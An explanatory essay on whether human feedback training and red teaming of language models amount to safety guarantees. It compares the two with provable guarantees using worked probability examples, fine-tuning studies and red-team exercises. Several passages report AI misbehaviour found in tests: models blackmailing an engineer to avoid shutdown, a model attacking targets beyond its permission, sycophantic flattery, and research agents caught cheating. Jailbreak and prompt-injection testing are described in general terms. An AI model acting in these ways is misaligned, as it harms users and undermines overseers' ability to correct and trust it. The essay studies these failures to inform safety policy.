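# When policy texts treat AI training and testing methods as safety guarantees

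## Training, testing and what counts as a guarantee

AI developers use human feedback training and red teaming to keep language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from producing harmful output. Human feedback training adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Red teaming means searching for ways the model still misbehaves. Both methods now appear regularly in policy texts, meaning the testimony, orders, fact sheets, pledges, statutes and codes in which officials and companies make or explain public rules and commitments. Readers can easily mistake a mention of either method for a promise about how the model will behave.

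CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, describes how people mistake red teaming for a safety guarantee. Someone who says "we will red-team this AI model for safety" is announcing a measurement, but people hear that the model will be safe afterwards. This is an informed impression drawn from a December 2024 workshop of academics, officials and company staff, not a count of how many readers make the mistake. Whether a text invites the mistake depends on its wording, and judging the wording requires a rough idea of what the methods are and what a guarantee would have to contain.

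### Making a model and looking for its faults

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text. The model learns to predict what comes next as an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it (its weights) after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers train it to do so in post-training, using further examples and rewards.

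Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a central method of post-training. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate those answers. People then rank alternative answers, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, which represent predicted human approval.

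In Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI provides much of the feedback that would otherwise come from human raters. Developers write a set of principles, and the AI applies them to criticise and compare answers. Spelda and Stritecky note that developers often replace human rankers with models to reduce costs.

CSET traces the name "red teaming" to American military war games, in which "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team", and then to computer security, where hired attackers try to break into a particular network. To red-team a language model, testers usually prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, to get it to produce output it should refuse to give. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, the general term for any test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Unlike a fixed set of exam questions, it lets testers adapt to the system they are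 testing.

CSET's workshop summary stresses that red teaming only tries to measure security and does not improve it. That is true of the exercise alone, but developers use the findings in further training. Spelda and Stritecky describe a cycle in which a red team finds prompts that draw out harmful behaviour, the developers repeat the training on those prompts, and the testers start again, sometimes for several rounds before and after release. Bengio and colleagues add that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, so no training targets a fault that nobody has found.

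The cycle also makes red-team results easy to misinterpret, because once the developers retrain the model, the public will use a different version from the one the testers examined. A report of flaws found and fixed describes the earlier version unless someone also tested the repaired one.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Here, "guarantee" means a statement that a named property holds over a stated range of conditions, with a stated strength and a basis for the claim. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers any firm promise.

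Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers a chatbot. The property might be that the chatbot does not reveal one customer's account details to another. The conditions would specify the software version, the languages, and whether the claim covers people actively trying to trick the chatbot or only ordinary customers. The strength could be "never" or "in fewer than one conversation in a thousand". The basis is what justifies the claim, such as a proof or a set of measurements. If the bank calls the chatbot safe without stating the property, it hasn't said what the chatbot is safe from. A regulator also needs the basis, because without it there is only the bank's word, which may be worth something but can't be checked.

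*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a guarantee into similar parts but sets stricter requirements. It asks for a safety specification, which states the property in mathematical form; a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and so fixes the conditions; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure and so supplies both the strength and the basis. It is a position paper for a research programme, and it argues that experimental tests alone cannot yield adequate guarantees for dangerous systems. The four-part definition leaves that question open. A guarantee based on tests would qualify if the person giving it could state the conditions and the strength honestly.

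A强 guarantee can be strong without being certain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda by AI scientists from several countries, includes under "guaranteed safety by design" both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a probability that can be guaranteed.

### From a record of work to a proof

Claims about a system differ a great deal in how much they commit the speaker to. The bank could make any of these four:

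1. Ten testers spent two weeks trying to make the chatbot reveal another customer's details.
2. The testers made 3,000 attempts, and none succeeded.
3. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one ordinary conversation in 1,000 reveals such details.
4. The database cannot release a record unless the customer's login matches it, whatever the chatbot requests.

The opening claim describes work done, and it would be just as true if the testers had broken the chatbot on the first morning. The tally of 3,000 failed attempts is a test result, but it only gives information about those attempts.

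The claim about ordinary conversations is a statistical bound. The testers' tally does not establish it, because red-teamers choose attacks to trick the chatbot rather than sampling conversations at random. To support the claim, the bank would need to find no leaks in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the kind its customers have. A chatbot that leaked once in 1,000 conversations would get through such a sample without a leak only about 5 per cent of the time, which is where the 95 per cent confidence comes from.

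Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They reason that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles on the same kind of roads. Being 95 per cent confident of that would take about three million such miles. They also point out that the inference could fail if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, because road conditions would then differ from those in the test.

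The claim about the database rests on a proof, and a proof covers every input in its range, including those no tester thought of. But the bank's proof applies only to the conventional software around the language model, and the model could still tell a customer the wrong balance. Proofs about the models themselves are much harder. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers could not yet scale such proofs to large models, and that the proofs assume the system will operate in the context it was tested for.

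A proof is also only as good as its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a behaviour proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in ten thousand per step over a thousand steps, that minimum is about 90 per cent. This is still a guarantee, since its strength is known, but it doesn't mean the system cannot fail.

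The same paper has a much finer scale for verification, with eleven levels from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, a standard set of tests at level 2, and a form of automated red teaming at level 4. At level 8, the tester can say after a limited run how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that limit is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8. That threshold is their own judgment, and they advocate proof-based methods, but the broad order from tests to bounds to proofs would be hard to dispute.

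### Two definitions on one page

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines both a provable guarantee and a testing method on the same page. US President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Section 3(j) defines a "differential-privacy guarantee" as protections that let people share information about a group while "provably limiting the improper access, use, or disclosure" of personal details about any one member. Section 3(d) defines "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

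Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means to protect the people whose data go into a statistical analysis. Analysts usually satisfy it by adding random noise to the results. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, give the formula. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M the analysis, and S any possible outcome. Then

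Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

The guarantee is that any outcome is about as likely with your data as without it, and ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, they can differ by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 10, the limit is roughly 22,000.

Set against the four parts, the two definitions compare as follows.

| Part of a guarantee | "Differential-privacy guarantee" | "AI red-teaming" |
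|---|---|---|
| Property | Limits on improper access, use or disclosure of personal information | None; examples of flaws to look for |
| Conditions | Sharing information about a group, with no detail on the data or the attacker | "Often in a controlled environment", which describes the test and not the reach of any claim |
| Strength | Open: no value or ceiling for ε | None |
| Basis | Proof ("provably") | None, though testing could become the basis of a claim |

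Even the privacy definition is incomplete. "Limiting" fits both an ε of 0.1 and an ε of 10. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, while many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. The drafters' wording also covers more than differential privacy guarantees. Differential privacy restricts what a published result can reveal about one person, but it does not protect the raw data in storage. Near and Darais point out that a breach there would nullify the guarantee. Preventing improper access to the database requires security controls.

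The drafters seem to have expected difficulties of this sort. Section 9(b) gave NIST a year to write guidelines for judging how well such protections work, including the common risks in putting them into practice. The order required this even for the one thing that these definitions call a guarantee, which has a theorem behind it. The final version of the guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), came out about six weeks after the order was rescinded. NIST's announcement gave the example of a software vendor who promises that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, a kind of claim that the guidelines should help a buyer examine.

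The red-teaming definition contains none of the four parts of a guarantee, which is not a defect, because it accurately describes an activity and includes no promise. Spelda and Stritecky cite the order as a case of policy-makers demanding safety guarantees. That reading is too strong for section 3(d), although elsewhere in the order the drafters wanted red-teaming tests "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems".

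### Activity, evidence, assurance

A policy text can use a training or testing method as a required activity, as evidence or as an assurance. An invented rule that requires the activity might read, "Before release, the developer shall red-team the model and keep a record of the exercise." A text that uses the method as evidence might say, "Over six weeks, twelve outside chemists failed to obtain a workable recipe for a nerve agent from the version now on sale." One that uses it as an assurance might say, "Because experts have red-teamed the model, the public can use it safely."

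A process requirement obliges a developer to carry out or document something whatever the results, while an outcome requirement obliges it to reach or demonstrate a stated level of safety. The two can be distinguished by asking what would break the rule or make the statement false. A developer breaks a process requirement by skipping the work or failing to keep the records. If testing reveals a serious safety problem and the developer records it but releases the model anyway, it has still complied.

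The sentence that reports evidence would be false if one of the chemists had succeeded. Readers can weigh that evidence, though careful ones will want more detail, such as how skilled the chemists were and what access they had. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

An assurance that a system is safe because it was red-teamed is false if the system harms the public, and red-teaming cannot by itself show that it won't. Assurances can still be legitimate. In the strict sense, an assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which can fall well short of a guarantee. Engineers sometimes set out the justification in a safety case, a structured argument that states its evidence and assumptions, and red-team results can be part of one. An assurance is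 inadequate when its only support is the name of a method.

Real sentences are often ambiguous about whether they describe a method or guarantee a result. CSET's example, "we will red-team this AI model for safety", describes an activity, but "for safety" makes it sound more like an assurance. "We trained the model with human feedback to be safe" is similarly ambiguous, since "to be safe" could be the aim of the training or its result. Where a sentence supports both readings, it is fairer to note the ambiguity than to accuse the writer of overclaiming.

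## What human feedback training guarantees

Human feedback training makes a model less likely, on average, to give answers that a reward model scores badly, on prompts like those in its training data. The mathematics of the method supports roughly that claim. A developer who claims more broadly that the model will refuse dangerous requests needs other evidence. There is now quite a lot of such evidence, some supporting the broader claim and some contradicting it.

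### The training objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how much data OpenAI used to turn its base model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

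A ranking of four answers amounts to six pairwise comparisons, and the reward model has to turn such comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for getting scores out of the results of paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

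P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

With equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a gap of 5 makes it 99.3 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made as closely as possible.

High scores cannot be the only aim of the last stage. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, report that language models often learn to produce nonsense if nothing holds them near their starting point. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and p(y | x) for the same probability in the model under training. The objective is to maximise

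E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is zero if they have not moved. The number β sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

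where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. In words, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). The proof is short. With p* defined this way, the objective for a prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first part does not depend on p, and the second part is at its highest, zero, exactly when p equals p*.

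Casper and colleagues note that the formula can be read as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The starting model's tendencies therefore still affect the result.

### A harmful answer at 1 in 600

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and the starting model has only two possible answers, a harmful one with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.8. The reward model scores the refusal 5 points higher, and β is 1. The odds of a harmful answer rather than a refusal start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e⁻⁵, about 0.0067, which gives 0.0017. The harmful answer now appears about once in 600 tries.

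That is about 120 times better than before, but no finite reward gap would reduce it to zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. An answer has probability zero after training only if it had probability zero at the start.

How much a rate of 1 in 600 matters depends on how many people ask. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a thousand sent this prompt once a week, they would receive more than 800 harmful answers a week. A developer could prevent the harmful answer to this prompt by setting the chatbot always to give its most likely answer, but that setting would make things worse on any prompt where the harmful answer is the more likely one.

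The figure of 1 in 600 also depends heavily on the numbers that went in. Keeping the starting probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8, other values give very different results:

| Score advantage of the refusal | β | Harmful answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 600 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 1.1 (people choose the refusal three times in four) | 1 | 1 in 13 |
| −2 (the reward model wrongly favours the harmful answer) | 1 | 2 in 3 |

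In the bottom row, training has more than tripled the rate of harm. The algorithm worked perfectly and the reward was wrong.

Of the four parts of a guarantee, the property here is a good score from the reward model, which may or may not track safety. The conditions are the training prompts and others like them, since the objective averages over only those prompts. The strength is an average, so a model can do very well overall and still do badly on a few prompts. The basis is weaker than the formula suggests, because the formula describes the optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and adjusts one set of weights that all prompts share, so someone has to measure the rate the model has actually reached.

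For prompts unlike those in training, the objective implies nothing. The model will still answer them, perhaps well.

### When the reward is wrong

Casper and colleagues sort the problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the language model. They also separate problems that better practice could fix from fundamental ones, which would need a different method, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. The survey is now three years old and its examples come from earlier systems, but several of its points concern the structure of the method and still hold.

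People can only reward what they can see and judge. In one experiment in the survey, people gave feedback on flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the viewer's line of sight, which the raters could not tell from reaching for the object. In another, people checking summaries written by a model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks a fundamental limitation.

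The people giving feedback also disagree. The survey cites three projects, including InstructGPT, in which raters agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63 and 77 per cent of the time. Training a single reward model treats this disagreement as noise, so the model reflects the majority's preferences.

Comparisons also record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so they leave out information that a policy on rare and severe harm needs. Suppose one style of answer is slightly more convenient than another in nine cases out of ten, but gets someone hurt in the tenth. Raters who look at one pair at a time will choose it nine times in ten, and the Bradley–Terry model will score it about 2.2 points higher. Unless the reward model can distinguish the tenth case, training will favour the dangerous style.

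Even when the reward is correct, the last stage has a problem, because the situations a model meets in use can differ from those in training. People who deliberately try to defeat the training still find failures, as they did when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

In April 2025, a faulty reward affected ChatGPT on a very large scale. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

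OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update therefore used more human feedback than the previous version, but the result was worse.

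Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

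OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests, so the tests shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, the two will tend to fail together.

### When someone trains the model again

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data to suit a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning that isn't meant to cause harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback on safety data. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary, widely used sets of instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330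 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5.

After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. With a second dataset, Dolly, the shares were 23.9 and 12.1 per cent. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer, so fine-tuning had changed which answer that was, and the results were not 1-in-600 chance draws. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7 per cent. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times the original share.

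Those models are old, but the weakness remains. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful test prompts. In the worst case across their experiments, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the unsafe share to 85.7 per cent. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The safety training used either imitation of good answers or direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

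Guo and colleagues think that safety training leaves a model's knowledge of harmful subjects largely in place and mainly adds a late step that routes such requests to a refusal. To check, they measured the signals in each layer of the model. After the fine-tuning, the signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had become stronger. This would explain why a few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. That result is much more encouraging than what Qi and colleagues found with their mixtures.

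As with red-team results, the developer's tests cover only the model version they were run on. If a tutoring company then fine-tunes that model on algebra problems, the earlier tests do not cover the tutoring product.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the topic of its training data, so that topic is a poor guide to the range of behaviour the training will affect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by giving harmful advice or deceiving people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

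The effect has limits. In twelve settings reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers used the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt lay from the training data. In all twelve, the harmful training affected the answer less when the prompt lay further away. Someone with access to the model could therefore estimate in advance which prompts are most at risk, but a member of the public who reads only that a company has "further trained" a model could not.

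### What the method achieves

Human feedback training can make a model much better than the one it starts from. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time (plus or minus 3 points). They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a text the user supplied, the rate of made-up facts fell from 41 to 21 per cent. Contractors who had provided no training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned the quirks of a few raters.

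The gains varied by property, even with one training process and one group of raters. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

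*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a more recent and more impressive case. In the study, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, invented claims and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to two days, training a model for about half an hour at a time, checking its scores and trying again. Few of the methods were classic RLHF. Many trained the model on selected answers of its own, and others used direct preference optimisation. The study is still a good indication of what this family of training methods can do when the failure is known and measurable.

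The design made it hard to get a good score cheaply. For each failure the agents worked against three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and never saw the questions themselves. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

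The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. They excluded methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also excluded the 39 of 1,601 attempts in which a monitor caught the agents cheating.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not worked on. The best methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results. Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers'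 ideas.

Closing 85 per cent of the gap may be close to a solution for some purposes, but it is not a guarantee. If a model had been honest in 60 of 100 test cases, closing 85 per cent of the gap would raise that to 94. That would be a fine result for a research project, but the model would still fail in six cases out of a hundred.

In the study, the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked against a single benchmark, so variety in the tests seems to explain much of the tenfold success. A developer's statement that it trained its model against "a deception benchmark" is therefore much weaker evidence than that success might suggest.

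### How far training carries

How a model behaves beyond its training prompts depends on generalisation, meaning whether behaviour learned in some cases carries over to others. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) divides the hope that good behaviour will carry over into two assumptions. The first is that a model that behaved well in training will behave well in the real situations that matter. The second is that it will still do so when given a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act on its own. The paper argues that researchers have neglected the second assumption.

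The second assumption failed for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where they could act through tools, the models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training. The great majority of the safety data at the time was ordinary RLHF chats without tool use, which had been good enough for models that mostly chatted.

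To correct the misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant always did the right thing. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on such close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers therefore consider it risky, because it improves the test results without doing much about the underlying problem.

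A quite different dataset worked better. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to misbehave. Training on this dataset improved results on the original test by the same amount with about 1/28 of the data, and it did help in a broader audit. Most of these experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, although the researchers say they have seen similar effects with both.

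*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides probably the best evidence that training good behaviour in one area can improve it in others. The researchers, at OpenAI, added a small amount of data to a model's normal reinforcement learning, in the form of realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained with the same amount of computing but without these conversations. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

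The trained model also held up better when the researchers later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. This result is preliminary because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The traits may explain the difference, or any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

Another OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had different results. It compared a model trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well with one trained on a similar set in which they behave badly. Both then received the same reasoning training. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the two were mostly alike in chat tests and showed no significant difference in tests with tools. The study tested training on documents, not human feedback, and neither model had any other safety training.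 Still, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents and stories about well-behaved AI clearly helped in tests with tools. The two groups used different documents and different models, and nobody yet knows which difference mattered.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents used in an earlier training stage. Anyone certifying models by their training method could not tell the two apart, even with the full fine-tuning dataset.

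Taken together, the 2026 studies support modest optimism about human feedback training, since good behaviour sometimes spreads to areas that nobody trained. They support very little confidence in predicting how far it will spread, so each model needs to be tested.

### Failures that nobody measured

Two models could have identical scores on all ten of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, even if only one of them gives wrong drug doses when a nurse writes in Portuguese. The scores, however good, could not show which one does. A limit on the rate of one failure implies a limit on another only if the two are connected, and the scores do not establish that connection.

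Training on some traits improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. That is a good reason to use the training, and it is sensible to guess that an untested failure would improve too. The guess would be a statistical argument if the 53 benchmarks were a random sample of everything that can go wrong with a model, but people build benchmarks for failures they have already noticed and know how to score. Chen and colleagues chose theirs partly because researchers had studied them widely, and they point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An untested failure could also improve and still be common, as when its rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

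Anthropic, for example, reported substantial progress on the blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then reported further kinds of failure in models from several companies, tested in simulated workplaces. The researchers searched deliberately for bad behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in normal use. The results do show that success on the blackmail test had not ruled out other kinds of failure.

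A developer may not know that anything is missing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI agents have spotted. The developer would then release a misaligned model, sincerely believing it was aligned, and any assurance they gave an official would be honest but wrong.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own prompts. Setting an upper limit on how often a model fails in use would require something like the bank's random sample of real conversations. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

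## What red teaming guarantees

Red teaming can prove that a model has a particular flaw, but not that it has none. If testers find no failures, they can sometimes calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, but a deliberate search for failures seldom meets the conditions for that calculation. Red teaming is still well worth doing because it finds problems that fixed benchmarks miss, often early enough for the developer to correct them.

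### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations searched the model for jailbreaks before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Jailbreaks are prompts or techniques that get a model to give help it should refuse.

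The testers used human experts and automated tools, and had experience with OpenAI's earlier models. They had "grey-box" access, which is more than a customer gets but less than an employee does. When the safeguards blocked a request, the testers could see which stage had blocked it.

OpenAI graded each jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. The damage matters because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code. The testers submitted records of their attacks so that OpenAI could reproduce and fix them. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

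OpenAI's own red team had more access, including to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. The internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into a system). OpenAI added mitigations and continued testing.

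A press release could therefore have truthfully announced either that four outside teams found no serious jailbreak or that internal red-teamers got the model to help with hacking. The internal findings may not have met the severity criteria, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, but each alone would give readers a very different impression of the model.

Other testers had less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo said the short testing period was one reason not to conclude much from the low rates of misbehaviour it saw.

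### What "red-teamed" can mean

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises that companies or news reports had described publicly. The exercises had little in common beyond being called red teaming. Five tested particular models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

| Question | Range across the six exercises |
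|---|---|
| Who tested? | Selected experts, crowd workers, conference visitors or other language models |
| For how long? | From 30–50 minutes per task for crowds to 6–7 months before release in two cases |
| With what access? | Usually the ability to send prompts; some experts had a version without safety guardrails |
| What counted as a failure? | From specific national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general |
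| What did the public see? | Examples of failures in three cases, including one full set of 38,961 attacks |
| Did anyone stop the release? | No |

Testers found problematic behaviour in every exercise. Releasing the models anyway may have been reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether they had. They also found that when time was short, some testers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones unexplored.

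The research literature was just as varied. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". That seems a fair criticism of the slogan, though the Astra exercise had a much clearer test of failure than most of the six.

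Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that the field had no established best practices. CSET's summary adds that people often confuse red teaming with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. If a model fails to give a tester a dangerous recipe, its safeguards may have worked, or the model may be unable to produce one. CSET suggests running the same test on a version without safeguards. If that version gives the recipe, the safeguards blocked it in the first test.

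Exercises also differ in how much of a product they cover. A chatbot connected to a search engine can fail in ways that the language model alone cannot, for instance by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, describes red teaming as an attempt to imitate real attacks on whole systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current practice focuses too narrowly on flaws in the model rather than the whole system.

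### Why finding nothing proves little

A tester who gets a model to reveal a customer's bank details has shown that it can happen. Even if a thousand attempts fail, a different one might still succeed. CSET therefore recommends treating red-teaming results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

OpenAI gave the model Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted other targets nearby that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI warned that Astra's rate of zero in this test did not establish that it would respect every such limit in the real world.

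The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then put Astra in a different simulation. The task was again a difficult hacking exercise, but this time internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Anyone who had seen only the first test might have concluded that Astra stays within its permissions.

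Red-teamers don't sample ordinary use, so a 5 per cent success rate for their attacks does not mean that 5 per cent of conversations go wrong.

### The rule of three

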